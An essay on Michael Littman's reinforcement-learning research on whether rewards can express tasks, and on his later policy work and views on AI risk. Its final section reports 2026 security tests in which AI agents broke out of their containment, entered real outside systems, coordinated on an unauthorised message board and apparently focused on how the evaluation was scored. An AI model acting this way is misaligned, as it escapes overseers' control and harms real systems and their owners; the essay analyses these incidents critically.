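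The ρ's are known numbers and only the rewards are unknown, so each of Alice's requirements is a linear equation or inequality. Linear programming, a standard technique for such systems, finds the rewards that maximize the margin ε by which the acceptable policies outscore the others. If this ε is above zero, those rewards are the function Alice needs, and otherwise no such function exists. In the alternating example, the requirements are V(12) = V(21), V(11) + ε ≤ V(12) and V(22) + ε ≤ V(12). Adding the two inequalities and using the equation above gives 2ε ≤ 0, so no reward function can express the task.

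Comparing every policy would take far too long, since 20 states with three actions each allow about 3.5 billion of them. When Alice names a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm checks only the unacceptable ones that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. That is enough because Bob can always improve a policy that isn't optimal by changing his action in one state, so any series of these improvements from outside the set to the best policy must pass through one of the policies the algorithm checks.

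By the same reasoning, it must be possible to get from any acceptable policy to any other by changing the action in one state at a time, passing only through acceptable policies. Policies 12 and 21 fail this test because both policies between them are unacceptable. Changing γ or the way Bob moves between states would therefore not make the task expressible. The argument also yields an inexpressible task in any environment with a real choice in at least two states. That nearly justifies the version of the theorem in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026), which covers every finite environment, whereas the 2021 theorem covers only some.

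If Alice may use only the rewards 0 and 1, deciding whether any reward fits an ordering of policies is NP-hard, or at least as hard as any problem in NP. The proof encodes a version of 3-SAT, a problem on which Littman once plotted progress. A task can also be expressible in each of two environments but not by the same reward in both. In the paper's example, the actions that keep Bob in place in one environment move him in the other, so the same policy settles in different states. This second proof covers only rewards for being in a state, and rewarding the actions directly would solve that case. Still, Alice can't safely assume that a reward she designed for one environment will express the same task in another.

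The authors then measured how common inexpressible tasks are. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and ran the algorithm on each set. Most settings used four states, three actions and a γ of 0.95. They varied six features one at a time, including the number of states, the randomness of the environment and how much the acceptable policies differed. In nearly every setting, some tasks were inexpressible. The share of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, as one would expect from the alternating example. But few people want a random set of policies, so these results are weak evidence of how often a designer would run into the problem.

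In a second experiment, Bob had to cross a four-by-three grid with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping sideways. Alice accepted only two very cautious policies, in which Bob, when near the fire, chooses a safe sideways move and waits for a slip to carry him onwards. Bob trained by Q-learning in 50 runs, each with 250 episodes of 10 steps. With the reward from the algorithm, he quickly learned an acceptable policy. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, he ended up slightly short of a perfect match. This doesn't show that one reward is better than the other, because the usual reward describes a different task, as the authors acknowledge. Alice also had to know the acceptable policies before she could build the reward, so the algorithm is more useful for studying rewards than for designing them.

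### The five axioms

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin et al., 2022) objected to defining goals as policies. If the goal is a policy, an agent achieves it by carrying the policy out, which leaves little need for intelligence. Two of the paper's four authors, David Abel and Will Dabney, had also co-written the 2021 paper. Littman was not involved in the reply.

The reply starts from preferences over histories, meaning sequences of what the agent observes and does, and over gambles between histories. Four of its axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classic theory of utility:

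- Completeness: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: preferences don't go round in a circle.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, some weighted coin toss between those two is exactly as good as the banana.

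Preferences satisfy these four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u whose expected value matches them. A reward follows at once, because Alice can pay Bob the change in u at each step. That reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, however. To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utility, if the same first step t comes before each of two histories A and B, then

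u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)], with γ(t) between 0 and 1

A shared first step can weaken or cancel a preference, but can't reverse it. Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward exists, with a discount that may vary from step to step, if and only if all five axioms hold.

The alternating task breaks the fifth axiom because the first step can reverse Alice's preference. She wants action 2 on the right if Bob took action 1 on the left, and action 1 if he took action 2. The other four axioms can still hold, which is why adding Bob's last action to the state works. *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022), the follow-up paper that Littman co-wrote, gave a general procedure for building such states. The unreachable-state case fails before the axioms apply. In the reply, preferences between policies depend on the histories they produce,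 and the two policies in this case produce the same histories.

So the two papers don't contradict each other. The reply also leaves open whether every reasonable goal satisfies the axioms, and goals with constraints are a serious difficulty. Suppose a delivery firm wants to be as fast as possible while keeping the chance of an accident at or below 1%. It rejects a fast route with a 2% risk in favour of a slow one with none. If a coin toss decides whether the van goes out at all, the fast route's overall risk drops to 1%, and the firm prefers it. That violates independence, and adding memory to the reward can't fix it, because no utility function represents the firm's preferences. A strict decision theorist might tell the firm to put a price on accidents instead. But regulators and engineers do set such limits, and it seems odd to deny that they have a goal.

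Researchers still dispute the hypothesis. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, who also co-wrote the 2021 paper, listed it among the field's dogmas. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the five-axiom theorem but argues that open-ended evolution is a kind of goal-directed behaviour the hypothesis was not designed to capture.

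### Easier ways to state a task

Littman responded by looking for better languages for telling agents what to do. He argued in the abstract for a talk, *Programming Agents via Evaluative Feedback* (Littman, 2022), that traditional rewards can make behaviours difficult to express. One alternative is linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The robot's task from 2017 becomes "touch nothing until you reach the goal", which means the same thing whatever the chance of slipping.

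An agent may be unable to learn a task specified in temporal logic. Yang, Littman and Carbin proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) that an agent can learn such a task with a guarantee of near-optimal performance only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it has succeeded. "Eventually reach the goal" does not meet this condition. Suppose one of two actions leads to the goal with a probability of one in a million per attempt and the other leads to a trap at the same rate. After 1,000 attempts, the agent has about a 0.1% chance of having seen anything that would tell them apart, yet always choosing the wrong action means certain failure. Discounted reward avoids the problem by giving very little weight to such distant events.

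The 2017 paper proposed a compromise called geometric linear temporal logic, in which every operator has a small, constant chance of expiring at each step. The agent also keeps a record of whether it has already touched something, the same remedy that later worked for the alternating task. *Do It for HER* (2026), by other researchers, continues in this direction by replacing the simple true-or-false statements in a temporal logic with richer formulas, so that designers can specify more complicated tasks.

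*Tiered Reward* (Zhou, Raman and colleagues, 2022), which Littman also co-authored, kept ordinary rewards but required only that they not lead to a policy clearly worse than another. It considered tasks with goals to reach and obstacles to avoid. One policy counted as clearly worse than another if it was never better at reaching goals or avoiding obstacles, and was worse at one or the other at some point in time. Most rewards that look sensible fail even this test. Of 1,000 random rewards for a small grid that ranked lava below ordinary squares and ordinary squares below the goal, 90.5% led to a policy that was clearly worse than some other.

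They proved that a simple rule prevents this in any environment of the kind:

r(obstacle) < r(ordinary) / (1 − γ) < r(goal)

The middle term is the total for wandering forever. If γ is 0.9 and an ordinary square carries a penalty of 0.9, that total is a penalty of 9, so the agent does better to enter lava with a penalty of 1 than to wander forever. A lava penalty of 10 would satisfy the rule. But the designer then no longer chooses between, say, a 5% better chance of reaching the goal and an 8% higher risk of lava. The rule guarantees only that the agent's choice won't be clearly worse than another. Someone also has to sort the states into good and bad ones first, which is the hard part for many real tasks.

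### What this means for aligning AI

The 2021 theorem shows that some tasks can't be written as a reward within a fixed description of the world. It doesn't show that systems trained on reward must go wrong. The two-state counterexample probably matters little for a language model whose trainers score a whole response together with the conversation that led to it, because the score can then take the relevant history into account. It could matter if the trainers cared about something outside the conversation, such as whether the model gives suitably varied advice to a thousand users.

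Language models face a more pressing difficulty because developers often train them on reward models fitted to many people's judgements. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) shows that these pooled preferences can form a cycle. If a third of raters rank three answers ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. Giving each answer a single score cannot reproduce these majority preferences. Describing the answers in more detail doesn't help, and may expose cycles that a cruder description had hidden.

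A system may fail to pursue a goal even if a reward function can express it. Optum's designers could have trained their algorithm to predict illness rather than cost, so their mistake did not come from a limit on what rewards can express. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the true reward exists but is too complex to write down exactly, so the agent optimises a proxy. Abel and colleagues set this problem aside by giving Alice a precise task. They also left out how rewards shape Bob's learning, so their work does not address whether a system trained on the right reward would end up pursuing the right goal.

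## From the National Science Foundation to Brown: Littman's views from 2022 to 2026

In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) offered funding for research on preventing AI failures such as "competently achieving unintended objectives". The 2021 paper on Markov reward had left this problem out. Three NSF divisions issued the call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), and Littman ran the one listed first.

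### Three years at the NSF

Baek (2025) reports in *Man + Machine* that Littman thought he had missed the excitement in AI, believing its great year had been 2016, when AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. He took over the Division of Information and Intelligent Systems in July 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

The division is the foundation's main home for AI research. Littman oversaw $200 million a year in research funding, according to Brown University's *Michael Littman Has Been Elected To The American Academy* (2026). He told Federal News Network that the division's core programmes dealt with using real-world data, building systems that work well with people, and understanding the strengths and limits of the underlying algorithms. In FedScoop's *Q&A*, he said the division also kept supporting older methods based on logic and hand-written knowledge. He explained that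 chatbots still behaved strangely because with machine learning "there's no obvious way to intervene to fix it". Like the AI100 panel in 2021, he expected the solution to combine machine learning with the older methods.

The safety programme offered $20 million over two years, in grants of up to $1.5 million. The NSF ran it with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, two linked funders with a long-standing interest in catastrophic risks from AI. Applicants had to say in plain English what safety meant for their system, list the conditions under which the system would be safe, and test the claim rigorously. The NSF also wanted better ways to monitor systems after release and to inspect their internal workings. It excluded projects that would make a system safer only by making it more accurate.

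On the available evidence, Littman played a limited part in the programme. A programme director from his division was one of the four official contacts, and Littman explained the programme in public, telling Federal News Network that keeping software safe while it continues to learn was "an outstanding problem". That shows he supported it, but not that he proposed it or chose the grants. The programme was also small. Its $10 million a year equalled 5% of his division's budget, and his division shared the programme with two others and the outside funders. Still, in 2017 he had seen no value in long-term safety work, and by 2023 he was publicly asking for research on how systems behave in unforeseen situations. But the call's examples came from fields such as health care, criminal justice and finance, so this research was closer to the practical safety work he had always approved of.

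Much of his other work at the NSF concerned who gets to do AI research. Companies could afford far more computing power than universities, and the National AI Research Resource was meant to narrow that gap by letting researchers apply to use shared computers and data, much as astronomers apply for telescope time. In Digital Disruption's *AI Expert Dr. Michael Littman*, a podcast recorded in his last months at the foundation, he said he had seen the resource grow from an idea in a report to a working pilot. He hoped to see it fully funded before he left.

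Littman also helped write federal policy. On his first day he learned that he was co-chair of a working group of government agencies and responsible for its National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, which came out in 2023. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden administration's order on safe and trustworthy AI. Littman told Baek that two years of work to carry out that order was "more or less taken off the table". A hiring freeze then stopped the NSF from recruiting his successor. His deputy, Wendy Nilsen, became acting director when he left that summer, as the NSF told its researchers.

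He thought some governments expected too much from AI. He told FedScoop that he had read official documents from other countries claiming it would help solve the climate crisis. Unless somebody had already written down the solution, he said, language models would not be able to "articulate something that we haven't already thought of". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis about three years later showed that this was wrong as a general claim about language models. He was more convincing about the climate, because people already know many ways to cut emissions and the harder problem is getting them adopted.

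### *Code to Joy* and AI that writes code

In October 2023 Littman published *Code to Joy*, a book arguing that everyone should learn a little programming. Each chapter takes one building block of programs, shows where people already use it, and introduces a machine learning method that can produce it. One chapter covers conditionals, which are rules of the form "if this, then that". In AIhub's *Code to Joy* (2023), an interview about the book, Littman said he had found a passage in a Jewish prayer book with 14 conditions to check before reading it aloud. The chapter then introduces decision trees, a method that learns a flowchart of such rules from examples.

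Littman wanted people to program mainly for the sake of their autonomy. If people don't learn to express what they want in a form that a machine can carry out, he said, companies will do it for them, and the machines will serve somebody else's interests.

AI that writes code on request is an obvious challenge to the book. Shortly before the book appeared, Littman told the podcast Value Driven Data Science that people who declared programming dead were wrong, because language models would not be able to debug themselves and because saying clearly what you want is itself a skill.

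He was wrong about debugging, which models now do routinely. Kinniment and colleagues report time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on checkable tasks, and a model probably couldn't complete such long tasks without finding its own mistakes. The podcast's host, Genevieve Hayes, said that ChatGPT had given her incorrect code every time she tried it, and that she knew only because she could program. That was a good argument for the book in 2023, but it weakens as models write better code.

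Littman's point about saying what you want has held up better. He told Digital Disruption that in his research, people trained in programming gave better instructions in plain English than people without that training. That fits his argument, but people who find it easy to break a task into steps may also be more likely to take up programming. Teaching programming to a randomly chosen half of a group would separate the two explanations. Other kinds of practice might work just as well. Littman compared building a large program to how his daughter organised people to put on a musical.

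The technology has also moved towards what he asked for. He had noticed that his dishwasher manual gave both a rule for loading the top rack and examples of what belonged there, whereas people gave computers only rules when programming and only examples when using machine learning. People can now give a chatbot both rules and examples in one request. This makes it much easier for non-programmers to get the software they want, but they usually depend on a company's model to write it. If they can't read the code, they also have to trust that it does what they asked. Checking software is therefore now a stronger reason to learn some programming than writing it.

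In August 2026 Littman still said that computer science students had to learn to program. He added that AI tools were "really undermining students' ability to engage deeply" with the thinking involved, according to Brown University's *Transcending the boundaries of AI and science at Brown* (2026). Brown University's *Q&A* (2026) reports that a committee he co-chaired had found that most Brown students used generative AI in their studies and that many worried about its long-term effect on their minds. The students' worries can't establish whether the harm is real.

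In Brown University's *Q&A with Michael Littman* (2025), he noted that hiring for entry-level work was already slowing because chatbots were well suited to what companies expect from new staff. He wanted universities to help graduates "leapfrog" over those jobs. But graduates would need more skill to do that, and he worried that the same tools make skill harder to acquire.

### Chatbots, chimps and fear

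As a joking first test of AI risk at the NSF, Littman asked the image generator DALL-E for a picture of a globe made of paper clips to hang on his office wall. The request referred to Bostrom's thought experiment in which an AI whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible turns the Earth and everyone on it into paper clips. Baek reports that the picture printed without incident. DALL-E could only make pictures, whereas Bostrom was writing about a machine that can make plans and carry them out.

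In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a *New York Times* columnist that it wanted to be free, powerful and alive. In Brown University's *Are AI chatbots off the rails* (2023), Littman compared such programs to improv artists, who accept whatever scene they are given and add to it. The columnist had kept asking about secret feelings, so the chatbot described some. Littman still gasped when he read its attempt to convince the columnist that his marriage was unhappy. He didn't think the chatbot had feelings, but he feared what its words could do to a vulnerable reader.

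Littman thought a machine couldn't be self-aware until it considered whether its actions would help it achieve a goal, such as staying in existence. Chatbots had broad knowledge but no goals, game-playing programs had limited goals but no such knowledge, and "no one knows how to knit these two threads together", though he saw nothing in the laws of the universe to prevent it.

Three years later, developers had largely joined them, which mostly closed one of the gaps Littman relied on in 2023. AI agents use a language model's knowledge to pursue a task over many steps, trying different actions and checking the results. That doesn't make them self-aware, because Littman gave a minimum requirement for self-awareness, not a sufficient one.

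In 2025 he told Digital Disruption that people should be "appropriately wary", neither rushing in blindly nor so frightened that they refused to try anything. He declined to call fear of existential risk from AI irrational. Humans may not be much more intelligent than chimps, he said, yet the survival of chimps depends on us, so a machine modestly more intelligent than people might control our future. He accepted that this was possible in principle but thought people shouldn't be "very worked up" about it.

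Some of his reasons had little to do with how likely the danger was. At a 2016 workshop at New York University, he had formed the impression that people warning of an imminent threat were knowingly exaggerating to get attention. He also thought that fear makes researchers less creative and that playfulness works better. His more relevant argument was that intelligence keeps turning out to be harder than it looks. For years it was easier to build a champion chess program than one that could find the moral of a children's story. He agreed that researchers had started to solve such problems, but said machines still couldn't join an organisation, absorb its values and remember what they had learned six months later.

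Littman then said he had recently asked the person who first taught him machine learning why neither of them had foreseen how far a program could get by predicting the next word. The answer was that they hadn't believed it. They had lacked the data and computing power to see the idea through, and Littman concluded that they had been "thinking too small". This should have made him less confident, yet he argued that researchers were more likely to fall well short of AGI than to create it by accident, because they didn't know the terrain. But not knowing the terrain is a reason to be unsure in both directions.

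By the time he was back at Brown, his standard answer to worried people was "it's not as bad as you think". He was blunter in Amii's *Why AI isn't as scary as you think with Michael Littman* (2025): "We're the people, we're in charge here. Programs are not in charge, they're programs". This could mean that people are responsible for what programs do, or that people can control them. People can be responsible for programs they can't control, just as an owner is responsible for a badly trained dog.

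### Can you defend the decision?

Littman focused on responsibility in a podcast interview that Potarazu and Knoop (2026) describe in *The 'Littman Test'*. He suggested that people who use AI to make a decision should ask themselves, "If somebody later asks me to defend this decision, do I have a defense?" He thought "the computer told me to" was a terrible defense. The interviewers named this question the "Littman Test" and expanded it to include explaining why the decision was made and accepting responsibility for the outcome.

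They connected it to a problem from reinforcement learning. An agent has to choose between exploiting what it already knows and exploring in the hope of learning something useful, as a diner chooses between a favourite restaurant and a new one. Potarazu and Knoop worry that if people leave both to AI, the machine will keep learning while people lose the ability to judge its answers. Littman did not accept that this was inevitable. He called AI the ultimate tool for both exploring and exploiting, depending on how people use it.

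A person can sometimes defend relying on a result they don't fully understand, if they have a good reason to trust the method behind it. A doctor can defend relying on a blood test without knowing how to build the analyser, provided the doctor knows how often the test is wrong. Mathematicians can likewise defend accepting the Riemann proof without reading all of it, because they trust the proof checker.

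The question works less well for AI agents. An agent may take thousands of actions between the instruction and the result, and no person decides on most of them. The person in charge can defend only the decision to let it run, and to do that they need a good idea of what it might do.

### Learning from consequences

In October 2026 Littman gave Scallan his fullest recent account of what AI still lacks. He said that combining reinforcement learning with deep neural networks had solved many hard problems "in a practical sense" without making them better understood. He said the systems needed an exhausting amount of data, had to encounter almost every possibility before they could make reasonable decisions, and didn't make the creative leaps that animals do.

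Some researchers had told him that the answer was simply more data. Littman agreed there was some evidence for this, but he didn't think examples alone could ever cover the full range of decisions needed for survival. He thought a system also has to experience the results of its choices and learn from them, as in reinforcement learning. About three weeks before the Riemann proof came out, he called this approach "quite effective" in mathematics, where a computer can check each proof.

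Littman gave home robots as an example of where AI was "very far behind". Developers were trying to fill warehouses with robots that would learn by doing, but he thought this was too slow because there were too many special cases. For example, a thousand robots working day and night would collect about 8.8 million hours of experience a year, so they would meet a situation that arises once in a million hours only about nine times. If a million households each used a robot for an hour a day, that situation would come up about once a day.

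Two results from the following month help test his claim. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That is impressive, but a production line is far more predictable than a home, and one failure in 25 would be a lot for a robot carrying hot soup. A robot that managed each step of a 20-step chore 96% of the time, and couldn't correct its mistakes, would finish the chore only 44% of the time.

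The other result is less impressive as robotics but a bigger problem for Littman's reasoning. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is too unreliable for home use, and a simulation leaves out much of what makes kitchens difficult. But general-purpose models are not built around experience in robot bodies, so knowledge from elsewhere seems to carry over to physical tasks. If it carries over well enough, robots won't need direct experience of every special case. Littman was right that household robots were far behind in late 2026, but his explanation gives less reason to expect them to stay behind.

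### Agents that left their tests

The most direct tests of whether people are in charge came from security exercises in the summer of 2026. In one, OpenAI agents spent several days breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate on site for six days, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). They reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

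In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models entered real outside systems during tests. The models had been told that everything around them was simulated, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

There is a good case that these incidents support Littman. People designed the tests, asked the models to practise hacking and failed to contain them properly. The people running the test had also given Anthropic's models false information, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. On this reading, the programs did roughly what people had set them up to do, and the remedy is better engineering and more careful staff, which is how Littman had long expected people to learn to control AI.

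The mistakes gave the agents the opportunity, but they don't fully explain what the agents did with it. Nobody told OpenAI's agents to find each other and organise. Anthropic judged its models' behaviour misaligned because they pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. A careful human tester given the same false assurance would have stopped to check. So the companies were responsible throughout, as Littman would insist, but for a time they did not control their agents.

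The agents' apparent aim also complicates his October proposal. METR found that OpenAI's agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Training an agent through the consequences of its actions can lead it to focus on whatever determines those consequences, which is often a score. The investigation doesn't establish that training caused the behaviour. If training did cause it, giving AI systems more experience of the consequences of their actions could make them more capable but also more likely to focus on the scoring, unless developers find a way to reward the work itself.
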